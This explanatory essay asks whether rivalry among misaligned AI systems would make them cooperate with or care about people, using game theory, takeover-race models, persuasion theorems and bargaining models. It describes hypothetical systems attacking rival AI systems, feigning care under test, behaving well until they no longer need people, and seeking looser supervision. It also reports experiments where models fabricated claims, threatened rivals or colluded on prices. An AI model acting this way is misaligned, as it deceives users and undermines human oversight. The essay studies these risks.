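# Do competing misaligned AI systems end up cooperating with humans?

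## What is being asked, and what would count as an answer?

A misaligned AI system reliably pursues goals its developers or users did not want it to have. Several companies now build advanced AI systems, so more than one system could turn out misaligned, and their goals might differ. Misaligned systems with different goals would be rivals if they competed for the same resources, users or influence. Some people hope that this rivalry would itself push the systems to treat people well, or even lead them to care about people.

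In one hypothetical case, misaligned AI system A runs a company's data centres and tries to control as much computing hardware as it can. Misaligned system B manages an investment fund and tries to make the figure in the fund's accounts as high as possible, whether or not the figure corresponds to anything useful. Neither goal includes people's welfare. The systems compete for the output of a new power station, which only people can build for now. A offers the town that owns the site free medical diagnosis for life, and B offers twice the market price for the land. The town benefits greatly from this competition. Ten years later, both systems own robots that can build power stations, so they stop making such offers.

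### Cooperation and concern

Cooperation with humans here means behaviour that leaves people better off than they would be without it, whatever its motive. By this definition, A and B cooperated with the town while the bidding lasted. Concern for welfare means giving weight to how another party fares for that party's own sake, not for what it can give in return. A and B had no such concern, and the town could not tell this from their offers. The offers could end without any change in either system's goals.

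Showing that AI systems cooperate with humans requires comparing how people fare with how they would have fared otherwise. This comparison can be difficult in practice, but it doesn't depend on the systems' motives.

Concern is harder to establish, because a system that only expects to need people later also has good reason to seem caring now. The informative cases are those where the system gives something up to help and gets nothing in return. The other party must have no leverage, meaning nothing it can withhold and no harm it can do if the two fail to agree, and the system must not expect to be observed or to meet that party again. An experimenter can also vary people's leverage while holding everything else fixed. If the help shrinks along with the leverage, the system is helping for what it gets in return. If the help stays level, the system may be acting from concern, or from a habit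 fixed by training that it follows whatever the effects. Changing what the other party needs would help to separate the two, since a system with concern would adapt its help, while a system with a habit would keep supplying what is no longer wanted. A system that suspects a test can behave as if it cared in all these cases, so a single generous act is weak evidence of concern.

People who expect competition to help usually have one of four mechanisms in mind:

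- Rivals bid against one another for people's custom or labour, and people pocket the proceeds.
- Rivals need allies against each other, which makes people worth recruiting.
- Repeated dealing teaches the systems that cooperation earns more than exploitation.
- Selection, meaning any process, market or natural, by which some variants of AI system spread and others disappear, favours variants that care about others.

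If they worked, bidding, alliances and repeated dealing would lead AI systems to cooperate with humans for as long as the conditions for cooperation lasted. Of the mechanisms listed, only selection would lead the systems to care about humans.

### The basic tools

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its central idea is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each party, in which no party can do better by changing only its own. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose A and B draw on the same power grid, and each can keep to its agreed share (cooperate) or take more (defect). In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

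| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A does better by defecting either way, and so does B, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Each then gets 1, but each would have gotten 3 if both had cooperated. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all lose if all do so.

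Repetition can change the result. Let w be the weight a party gives to the next round relative to the present one, between 0 and 1. One can also read w as the chance that there will be a next round. Suppose both parties follow a simple rule: cooperate until the other defects, then defect for ever. A party that keeps cooperating collects 3 in every round, which is worth 3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3/(1 − w). A party that defects at once collects 5 now and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + w/(1 − w). Cooperation is at least as good when

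3/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + w/(1 − w), which simplifies to w ≥ 1/2.

At w = 0.9, the totals are 30 for cooperating and 14 for defecting. At w = 0.2, they are 3.75 and 5.25, so cooperation collapses.

Repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because permanent mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every value of w. The rule also needs an open-ended future. If both parties know which round is the last, they will defect in it, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. A date after which one party no longer needs the other, such as the arrival of the robots in the example, works much like a known last round.

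Everything also rests on the punishment hurting. Raise what A gets under permanent mutual defection from 1 to 2.5, and A must weight the future at 0.8 before it will cooperate. Raise it to 3 and no weight below 1 is enough. A patient system with little to lose from a quarrel has no more reason to keep its word than an impatient one with a lot to lose. (None of this requires that A and B's cooperation be good for people. When parties that were meant to compete cooperate at a third party's expense, the word for it is collusion.)

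The same idea appears in bargaining theory as the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if bargaining fails. Suppose a joint project would yield 10, A could get 6 on its own, and people could get 1 on their own. The two sides are then bargaining only over the remaining 3, and A will refuse any deal that gives it less than 6. Leverage matters because using it would lower what the other side gets without a deal. A bargain over time also requires commitment, which is the ability to bind yourself now to terms you might later want to break. Without it, the other side can rely on a promise only if keeping it will be in the promiser's interest when the time comes.

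These tools describe parties that calculate which strategy benefits them most. Many AI systems instead learn a strategy by reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned high reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents at once in a shared environment, each on its own reward. These agents need not calculate an equilibrium. They may learn a strategy that rewards cooperation and punishes defection, or they may settle into mutual defection, and we can find out which only by experiment. If they do learn to cooperate, that shows that cooperation earned reward under the training conditions, but it is not yet evidence that the agents care about others.

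### Would there be several rivals?

All of this assumes at least two systems, and people disagree about whether there would be more than one. The economist Robin Hanson is perhaps the best-known advocate of the view that many systems are more likely than one. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* gave little space to the possibility of many systems, as the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 17* points out.

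The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have built a model of the question. It concerns AI systems that are generally capable, seek power and can improve themselves. The first such system has a motive to disable any other that might one day obstruct it, and the second has a motive to protect itself. An attack, in their sense, permanently disempowers a target that has not completed a defence. Three lengths of time decide the outcome. Attack time is how long the leader needs to plan and carry out its attack, defence time is how long the follower needs to put up a defence, and lag is how far the follower's development runs behind the leader's. One system wins if

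attack time < lag + defence time.

The time each system takes to mature drops out, because it delays both sides equally.

Day 0 is when the leader can start planning. With an attack time of 30 days, a defence time of 15 and a lag of 10, the follower starts on day 10 and has its defence ready on day 25, five days before the attack, so two systems remain. If the lag is 60 days instead, the attack lands a month before the follower can start, and only one system remains. With these attack and defence times, the follower survives only if the lag is less than 15 days.

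The inequality favours the attacker because a follower that starts late must defend faster than the leader attacks. If defence takes longer than attack, the follower fails however short the lag. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein illustrate this with an observer who expects the lag to be months and attack and defence to take days. Given the probabilities they assign to this observer, the chance that a single system prevails is at least 92%. The inputs are assumed, so this figure illustrates how the model behaves and is not a forecast.

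The paper relaxes four of the simple model's eight explicit assumptions. It lets the systems weigh gains against losses before acting, lets either one attack or defend, makes them unsure which is ahead, and adds more systems. Weighing gains against losses changes little by itself, because a leader that stands to gain enough will attack unless failure would do it serious harm, for instance through lost trade or retaliation. Uncertainty about who is ahead and a larger number of systems both make defence more attractive, so several systems are more likely to survive.

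Four assumptions stay in place:

- The three times settle the outcome with certainty, with no element of chance.
- There is only one round.
- Each system chooses without knowing what the others have chosen.
- Bargaining cannot avert conflict.

Two of these assumptions rule out repeated dealing and bargains, which hopes about competition depend on. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein do defend the assumption about bargaining. War harms both sides, so rational parties should generally prefer a settlement, but the political scientist James Fearon identified conditions under which they may not. They may have private information and reason to lie about it, or they may be unable to commit to the terms. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think both conditions would hold between AI systems. Making concessions to the leader gains a follower nothing if the leader can still benefit from attacking afterwards, and may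 make the leader stronger. They grant that large gains from trade could give a leader reason to keep a bargain.

This argument bears on cooperation with people as well as on how many AI systems survive. If a powerful AI system cannot credibly promise to spare a weaker one, it is hard to see why its promises to people would be more credible. The model does not cover conflict between AI systems and people, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say would look more like conventional war. They lean towards thinking that several systems would be safer for people than one, partly because of a thought experiment in which a tenth of AI systems are aligned, but they also warn that people could become casualties of a long conflict among the systems.

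A winning attack may also be less available than the model assumes. In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) argues that a small lead is usually not decisive, noting that the United States did not gain control of the world when it alone had the atomic bomb. In Wu's view, resisting domination usually takes less time than achieving it, which in the model's terms means short defence times and long attack times.

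### How close the leading developers are

The lag is the only quantity in the model with anything like current data. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks into a capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led that index for 352 days from March 2023. After that, 17 models held the lead in the period up to June 2026, each for less than 100 days and for a median of about seven weeks.

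A new leading model often comes from the developer that already had the lead, so frequent changes of leading model don't necessarily mean a close race between developers. OpenAI made ten of the 13 record-setting models on Epoch AI's list from September 2024 to June 2026. It held the lead from April to November 2025 while its own models replaced one another at the top. A successor from the same developer may not be a rival if it has the same goals. Many of the margins are also thin. Epoch counts any increase as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error, and it revises its estimates of past scores as new results come in. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is just below OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro in one edition of the data and just above it in a later one.

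The gaps between developers narrowed further in the autumn of 2026. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 on the index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. By late October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had tied Astra for first place and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was level with Fable 5.1, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. On a different index, from the firm Artificial Analysis, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon then took first place (PYMNTS, *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*), before Claude Fable 5.2 passed it (PYMNTS, *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*). Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four.

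A close race between products can still have a single winner. Epoch's leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or one point every 26 days or so, which makes the two-point gap between Astra and Fable 5.1 roughly 52 days. That is short by the standards of most industries, but it is more than three times the lag a follower could survive in the worked example. With a defence time of 15 days, two systems would remain only if an attack took longer than 67 days.

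The conversion from points to days is rough, though, and so is using product release dates to estimate the model's lag. This is partly because the model measures lag from when a system comes into existence, and developers use their systems, or share them with partners, before releasing them to the public. Anthropic's partners were using Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix software flaws before its public release, as Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) noted in July. The true lag could therefore be longer or shorter than the gap between launches.

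A single score also doesn't show what each system is good at. In Lee's breakdown, Astra leads Fable 5.1 overall and in mathematics but trails it in software engineering, 164 to 167. An attack on another AI system would depend on particular skills, probably in cybersecurity, where the developers may rank differently again. The relevant lag is between the first two systems able to disable a competitor permanently. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect this lag to shrink as more developers join the race and to grow if capabilities advance in unpredictable jumps. A seven-week lag between ordinary product launches could become much longer if the leader makes such a jump and nobody else knows how to repeat it.

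## Does competing for users make misaligned AI systems serve them?

If several misaligned AI systems coexist, they may compete for users, as chatbot makers do today. A user who can leave for a rival has some leverage, so each system may have to serve her well to keep her. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) give the strongest formal argument for this in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*. They prove that, under certain conditions, a user choosing among several misaligned systems does almost as well as she would with a single system that shared her goals exactly.

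### How the game works

The argument builds on Bayesian persuasion, a model by the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow. In their model, an informed party commits in advance to a rule for what it will reveal, and a listener who knows the rule decides what to do. Collina and colleagues allow several informed parties and replace the single message with a conversation. Their game has four steps:

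1. Each AI provider commits to a conversation rule, which settles how its system will reply at every point in any conversation. Releasing a model with fixed weights is roughly this kind of commitment.
2. The user learns every provider's rule, then chooses how to question the systems and how to act on their answers.
3. A particular case comes up. The user knows some of the facts, and the AI systems know others.
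4. They talk, and the user acts. Her action and the facts of the case determine how well she does and how well each provider does.

The providers choose their rules at the same time, and each foresees how the user will respond. The theorems describe how well the user does in the Nash equilibria of this game. A provider could be a company with commercial interests or an AI system with its own goals. Either way, it cares about what the user does, and wants to be consulted only to influence that.

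### Biases that cancel

The proofs need an assumption about the providers' goals. Let u(a, y) be the value to the user of taking action a when the facts are y, and let U₁(a, y), …, Uₖ(a, y) be its value to each of the k providers, all on a scale from 0 to 1. There must be weights w₁, …, wₖ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

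for every action and every set of facts. In words, some weighted average of the providers' goals comes within ε of the user's goals, apart from a constant that raises or lowers every option equally. Mathematicians call the set of all such weighted averages the convex hull, so this is the convex hull condition. No single provider has to be close to the user.

For example, a doctor chooses between two drugs with advice from two AI systems. Some patients have a hidden risk of a side effect, which makes drug B worth 0.3 less to everyone.

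| | Doctor | Adviser 1 | Adviser 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A, any patient | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Drug B, patient not at risk | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Drug B, patient at risk | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Both advisers are biased. Adviser 1 prefers drug A and Adviser 2 prefers drug B for every patient. But in each row the average of the advisers' values equals the doctor's value, so the condition holds with equal weights and ε = 0.

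Suppose half the patients are at risk and only the advisers can tell which. If Adviser 2 were the only one available, it would tell the doctor nothing. She would then prescribe drug B to everyone, since it is worth 0.65 to her on average and drug A only 0.6. Adviser 2 would get 0.85 and Adviser 1 only 0.45. If Adviser 1 is also available, it can offer to report truthfully which patients are at risk. The doctor accepts, and all three get 0.7.

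No arrangement that gives the doctor less than 0.7 can last. Her result is always the average of the advisers' results, so at least one adviser would also get less than 0.7 and would gain by offering the truth. The general proofs work in much the same way. Adviser 1 still prefers drug A for everyone, so it cooperates with the doctor without any concern for her or her patients.

Collina and colleagues prove three main results, for users who behave in different ways:

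- A fully rational user who can consult every system gets within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned system would give her. This assumes that if any one provider switched to the conversation rule that is best for her, she would end up acting the same way whichever provider it was. The assumption holds if an aligned system could lead her to the best action given all the facts.
- A user who honestly reports her beliefs at each turn, and who usually but not always takes the action she thinks best, also does nearly as well as possible. An aligned system need only be able to give her roughly the right value for each action. Honest conversation achieves this if her information and the AI system's are substitutes, so that each is less useful to someone who has the other. The guarantee shrinks by 2ε, by an allowance for errors in her estimates, and by at most ln(n)/λ for her imperfect choices, where n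 is the number of actions and λ is how reliably she picks the better one.
- A user who evaluates all the systems and then deals only with the best one gets within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned system would give her, with no further assumption about who knows what. This resembles a firm that tries several products and signs a contract with one provider.

In all three results, users have the same values. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the game to users with different values and lets each provider commit to a separate conversation rule for each user.

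Collina and colleagues use a courtroom example to show that having several opinions is not enough to get the full benefit from them. A defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. The right verdict is worth 2 to the judge and the wrong one is worth 1. The prosecutor always prefers conviction, the defence lawyer always prefers acquittal, and the values they place on each outcome add up to the judge's. If each side ignores the other when planning, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer reveals just enough to get half of the guilty acquitted along with all of the innocent. The judge then averages 5/3 instead of a possible 2. She gets the full benefit only if the two sides take each other into account.

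### Biases that do not cancel

Suppose there is also an option C, a treatment programme that gives AI systems in general more resources. It is worth 0.3 to the doctor and 0.9 to each adviser. Both advisers prefer C to drug A, so any weighted average of their values is higher for C. The doctor prefers drug A, so no set of non-negative weights can recover her values. The constant doesn't help, because it moves every option by the same amount. The smallest achievable ε is 0.3, so the theorems now guarantee the doctor only 0.7 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.1, which is less than the 0.3 she would get from even the worst option.

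Even if the guarantee is empty, the patient may avoid harm. If she knows what C is worth to her, she will never choose it. But if programmes like C have usually worked well and only the advisers can tell that this one is bad, she will choose it unless one of them warns her. If she is not at risk, Adviser 2 has a reason to warn her, because it values drug B at 1.0 and C at 0.9. If she is at risk, both advisers rank C first, so neither gains by warning her.

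Competition therefore cancels biases that differ between systems but not the ones they share. Whether it would protect people depends on which kind of bias misaligned systems would have.

Some biases clearly differ between AI systems. Collina and colleagues imagine drug companies that each sponsor a medical AI system favouring their own products. Each drug has a single maker, so the favouritism cancels out if every relevant company has a system on the market. Political slants that developers build into their models could cancel out in the same way.

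They also suggest that the errors in failed attempts at alignment might cancel out. Suppose every developer aims at the user's values and misses at random, with errors that are independent and average out to zero. Then a large enough group of systems will satisfy the convex hull condition with equal weights. With 100 combinations of action and facts, their formula gives about 415 independently trained systems as enough to be 95% sure of an ε of 0.1 or less, though fewer might do. But only a handful of developers are near the frontier, and they use similar methods and overlapping data, so their errors are unlikely to be independent, and adding more systems does not reduce an error that they all share.

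Systems with very different goals may also seek the same things, because money, hardware and freedom from supervision are useful for almost any goal. The data-centre system and the fund system in the opening example had unrelated goals, but both sought the town's power station. Seeking the same thing does not always give systems the same bias, since each of these two would warn the town against giving the station to the other. But they would agree on choices that help AI systems generally, such as a law that loosens human supervision of all of them. No rival has a reason to warn people about those choices, on which people could have the most to lose.

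### Tests of the condition

Collina and colleagues tested for the convex hull condition in three datasets by checking whether a weighted combination of AI systems' judgements was closer to the user's than any single system's.

ETHICS is a collection of moral scenarios. The researchers told the language model gpt-4.1-mini to answer as an ordinary person with common sense, and treated its scores on 1,000 scenarios as the user's values. The "misaligned systems" were the same model given 100 rewordings of that instruction. With all 100 available, the best weighted combination had a mean squared error about 52% lower than that of the best single system. For MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, the user's values were the average ratings of real viewers. There, the best combination's error was about 75% lower than the best single system's, or 71% lower when the researchers required the weights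 to add up to 1. Results were similar when the 100 systems were variations on six distinct characters, such as a utilitarian and a legal analyst for the moral scenarios, or fans of different genres for the films.

An experiment on OpinionQA, a dataset of answers to Pew Research opinion surveys, tested how well combining nine language models' answers could match individual respondents. On the four surveys reported, with 50 respondents sampled from each, the best combination consistently matched respondents better than the best single model.

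This is decent evidence that differing biases can cancel, but weak evidence about shared ones. In the ETHICS test, one model supplied both the user and the systems, so the test could not detect any bias of that model relative to real people. In the MovieLens test, the simple average of the systems did worse than the best single system. Independent errors should largely cancel in an average, so the systems were probably wrong in similar ways. The researchers also measured average error, while the theorems require a limit on the largest error, and an average can hide one option as bad as C. AI systems had nothing to gain from any of the questions.

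They also simulated the version of the game in which the user picks one system, using small tables of values with up to six providers and no language models. The simulated providers took turns changing their rules until none could gain by changing again. The researchers also searched separately for the equilibrium that was worst for the user. She never got less than the guaranteed amount, though she sometimes got no more. In most cases, going from one provider to two improved her result significantly. These simulations support the mathematics, but they cannot show that real AI systems would reach an equilibrium. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that equilibria of such games are hard to compute, and that they assume a user who draws the right conclusions from what she hears.

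### Training models to win approval

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over an audience and found that the models usually became less honest as they became more successful. They used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on three tasks: sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the product description, biography or article.

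For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, each played by gpt-4o-mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version that the majority preferred. In a variation they call text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They compared the trained and untrained models on new items and used gpt-4o to check the messages for harmful content. The table gives the results for text feedback. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the trained model won against its untrained version, and the other rows give the share of messages with each kind of content before and after training.

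| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: win rate | 50.5% | 55.9% |
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections: win rate | 53.0% | 54.9% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections: populism | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media: win rate | 57.5% | 52.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

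Harmful content rose in nine of the ten comparisons. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. Another wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people, when the figure in the article was at least 78.

The absolute increases are mostly small. In their abstract, El and Zou report a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, or about three more posts in every hundred. They also pair a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training methods, and their election figures come from different models. The win rate of Llama's sales pitches was nearly six percentage points above chance, while misrepresentation rose by only 0.3 points. Unless gpt-4o missed a lot of misrepresentation, most of the extra success must have come from better writing, with some additional falsehood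 as a by-product.

Some of the measures are also crude. A message counted as disinformation if it contained any number missing from the source, even a true one, and as populism if it used charged phrases such as "fight for the people."

Real people preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, which is close to the simulated result. This shows that the gain in persuasiveness carries over to people, but it doesn't show that falsehoods caused the gain. El and Zou also repeated the training with a simulated audience whose members were described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The gains in success remained. On average, misrepresentation rose by 18% and populism by 19% in relative terms, while disinformation in elections did not change and unsafe encouragement fell by about 6%.

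El and Zou's results are better evidence about the effects of rewarding approval than about the effects of competition. In training, both messages came from the same model, and El and Zou did not train a comparison model on approval without a rival message. A monopolist that trained its model on customer ratings might have seen the same effect.

Other experiments do make agents compete. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents bid for contracts and revised their own strategies, and they drifted towards deception. According to the paper, its text-based setting may not capture the long-term effects of reputation, which is probably the main thing that keeps real contractors honest. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), Li, Acquisti and colleagues examined 13 more advanced models that ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year.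 Nobody had told the models to deceive, but 12.6% of the 2,583 emails between businesses contained false claims, manipulation, threats or attempts to coordinate prices (a form of collusion discussed in a later section). About 65% of these emails were false factual claims. The models' recorded reasoning confirmed a harmful intent in only 33 of the 218 flagged cases where reasoning was available, so many of the false claims may have been mistakes. The emails also went to rival businesses, so they are only indirect evidence of how the models would treat customers.

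### Approval and benefit

The theorems are compatible with *Moloch's Bargain* because the users in each choose on different grounds. Collina and colleagues assume a user who correctly works out how much each system would benefit her. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou's audience saw only the two messages. A simulated shopper could not read the original product description, try the product or return it, so a model could win only by sounding better.

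Suppose one system gives users a benefit of 0.8 and describes it accurately, while a rival gives them 0.5 and makes it sound like 0.9. Users who judge by results choose the honest system, but those who judge by descriptions choose the rival, so the honest system must exaggerate too or lose them.

If users judged results perfectly, and the systems wanted only to be chosen, competition would work even without the convex hull condition, because a system could win users only by giving them better results. If users judge by impressions, the wish to be chosen becomes a shared bias, much like option C, because every system gains more from being persuasive than from telling users a duller truth.

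How well competition works should therefore depend on what users can check. A programmer can run the code an AI system writes. The buyer of the watch case finds out what it is made of when it arrives, but someone who reads the post about the bombing will probably never learn that the figure was wrong. Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that the pressure to release new models has given companies strong incentives to build better alignment tools. This is plausible for faults that customers notice, such as ignoring instructions, but less plausible for faults that please them.

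Several things could make checking easier. El and Zou point out that real users have outside knowledge and might penalise fabrication. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) proposes reputation penalties that a marketplace operator could impose on dishonest agents. Rivals can also expose each other. Collina and colleagues compare their simulated competition with AI debate, a proposal in which two systems argue before a human judge in the hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. El and Zou's models could not answer each other. A rival seller that could examine the watch case would have a strong incentive to tell shoppers that it was not silicone.

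A misaligned system that behaves well until it no longer has to would be much harder to catch. The theorems assume that each provider has committed to a fixed conversation rule and that the user knows the rule. In practice, she would judge a system by its past conduct, and a system waiting for a better opportunity could pass any trial period. Collina and colleagues expect the commitment assumption to become less realistic as AI agents retain more memory and change over time. Their results also apply only while the systems still want something that depends on the user's choice, and that may change once they no longer need people.

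## Would AI systems that no longer need people go on trading with them?

In the opening example, systems A and B stopped making offers to the town once their robots could build power stations. Several writers think trade would continue after that point, and none of them assumes that AI systems would care about people. They claim that even a very capable misaligned system would achieve its goals better by trading with people than by ignoring or attacking them.

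### The case for lasting trade

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith accepts that AI may one day be better than people at every task, but argues that people could still have well-paid work. Suppose a certain amount of computing power lets an AI system provide a medical appointment worth $1,000, while an appointment with a human doctor is worth $200. If the same computing power could produce $2,000 of electrical engineering, using it for medicine wastes $1,000. So it makes more sense to leave the patients to the human doctor, even though the AI system is five times better at the job. Economists say the doctor has a comparative advantage in medicine, because she gives up less by practising it than the AI system would.

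The argument works only if something limits the amount of AI without also limiting people. Computing power could be that limit because people don't need chips to live, but energy could not, since people need it too. Smith concedes that if energy were all it took to make more AI, starving people could be profitable. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, and their numbers still collapsed once the land and care they needed were worth more elsewhere. He thinks chip production has bottlenecks besides energy, because the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years while energy prices have changed little. When he reposted the 2024 essay two years later, he suggested legal limits on the land and energy that data centres can use.

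In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), Robin Hanson argues that people should rely on law to protect them, and he compares living among very capable AI systems to retiring abroad. A retiree has few skills to sell, so she looks for a country with low prices where nobody will rob her, and she has little reason to care about her neighbours' values. Hanson expects people to live comfortably on "retirement income" from what they own, as long as AI systems keep the peace with people under the same law they use among themselves.

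Matthew Barnett, who has argued for granting AI systems legal freedoms, makes the related argument that AI systems usually lose less by compromising than by going to war. An attempted takeover could fail, and the plan could be discovered first, especially if it needs many allies. A very capable system could instead earn high wages and buy what it wants. Barnett also points out that today's AI systems will become obsolete too, so they have a reason not to set a precedent for robbing those who are obsolete.

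*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, which this kind of trade would need. At present, a company owns its AI systems and may delete or retrain them at will. A capable misaligned system would therefore expect people to shut it down, and people would expect it to resist. The paper models this as a prisoner's dilemma in which both sides attack. Courts could not enforce a contract not to go to war, because they would not survive the war. But they could enforce small contracts, such as computing power in exchange for a vaccine, and the two sides could repeat these indefinitely. In the paper's example, a successful attack brings the attacker 5,000 and each trade brings each side 3, so after 1,667 trades each side has earned more than it could have gained by attacking.

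Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade reduces violence among people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups today. In an experiment, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. But these groups could all keep gaining from one another. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would fail if people had nothing left to offer, and they exclude AI systems that could reliably overpower humanity. Their model also treats all AI systems as a single player, so it leaves out rivalry among them.

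### What an AI system will pay

The optimists mostly compare peace with war. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, compares the peaceful bargain with life before AI. In this model, people and an AI system divide one unit of resources, such as land, energy and materials. People get a share x, and the system gets the rest. People's payoff is

u(x) = 1 − e^(−sx),

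where s is the productivity of resources in human hands. Before AI, people had all the resources and s was 1, so their payoff was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. This is the baseline. AI raises s, which means that people can be as well off as before with fewer resources. If s is 5, a share of 0.2 is enough, because 5 × 0.2 = 1. In general, they need a share of 1/s.

The system's output is κ(1 − x), where κ is its capability, as long as people get at least the share m that sustains their labour and institutions. Below that threshold, output falls to θκ(1 − x). Here θ is the system's independence, the fraction of its output that it keeps if people stop contributing. At 0 it can produce nothing without people, and at 1 it loses nothing. The system's payoff is

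(1 − α) × its output + α × people's payoff,

where α measures its concern for people. For now, let α be 0.

Without people's help, the system could keep all the resources and produce θκ. With their help, it produces κ(1 − x). Trade is worth more to the system only if 1 − x is greater than θ, so it will give up a share of less than 1 − θ. People need more than 1/s to beat their baseline. Both sides can gain only if some share meets both requirements and also reaches the threshold m, which gives the condition

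θ < 1 − (the larger of m and 1/s).

If s is 5 and the threshold m is negligible, exchange can leave people better off than before AI only while independence is below 0.8. This limit doesn't depend on capability, because capability raises the system's output with and without people in the same proportion. A system that becomes a thousand times more capable, but still needs people for half of its output, can still give them as large a share as before.

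Comparative advantage means that independence is below 1, so the system has some reason to hire people. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out that the principle implies some human labour will keep some value, but doesn't determine wages or who gets the gains. An employer will pay no more for an hour of human work than the cost of the computing power that could replace it. Smith expects the price of computing power to rise as AI's uses become more valuable, but the amount needed to replace a worker may fall. If the price rises tenfold and the amount falls to a hundredth, the most an employer will pay falls by 90%.

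Even when a good deal is possible, people may not get it. Bargaining guarantees them only their disagreement point, which Mohseni sets at (1 − δ) times the baseline. Here δ is the fraction of their former payoff that people lose if bargaining fails, either through violence or because the system outbids them for land and energy. If δ is 0.5, the disagreement point is about 0.32. With a negligible threshold, a system with overwhelming bargaining power would leave people with barely more than that, even if it could produce nothing without them. This would still be cooperation, since people would do worse without the deal, but they would be worse off than if AI had never arrived.

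### How far rivals raise the price

Competition can take away much of that bargaining power. Suppose several AI systems want to work with people, who can work with only one of them. The winner produces κ(1 − x), and each loser produces θκ. Each system raises its bid, x, until winning is no better than losing, at x = 1 − θ. Competition therefore gives people the entire value of their cooperation, but can't give them more. The table shows the result when s is 5 and the threshold is negligible.

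| Independence | Share that rivals bid | People's payoff if they accept | Compared with the baseline of 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.99 | Better |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.92 | Better |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.63 | The same |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.39 | Worse |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Worse |

At an independence of 0.9, the winning bid would leave people below the baseline. They could refuse it, but they would then get their disagreement point, which is also below the baseline if δ is above 0. A hundred rivals would bid no higher than two rivals would, because having more rivals doesn't make people's help worth more to any of them.

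Below that limit, competition can leave people much better off. At an independence of 0.5, a single system with overwhelming bargaining power would leave people with about 0.32 if δ is 0.5, while rivals would leave them with 0.92. Mohseni also follows an illustrative path, with s at 3, on which the system's capability, independence and bargaining power rise together. Exchange with a single AI party stops keeping people above the baseline when independence is about 0.34, because the party's bargaining power grows. By the bidding formula, competition would keep them above it until independence reached 0.67. These numbers depend on the assumed path and are not forecasts, but they suggest that rivalry could give people considerably more time.

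But the systems would have to actually compete. As Mohseni notes, copies of one model, or several systems run by one developer, may bargain as one party. People can also undercut one another if a system can buy the same input from any of several identical groups. The groups then bid down the price until each gets only its disagreement point. The town in the opening example did well because A and B both wanted its power station. If ten towns had offered equally good sites, the towns would have had to compete with each other too.

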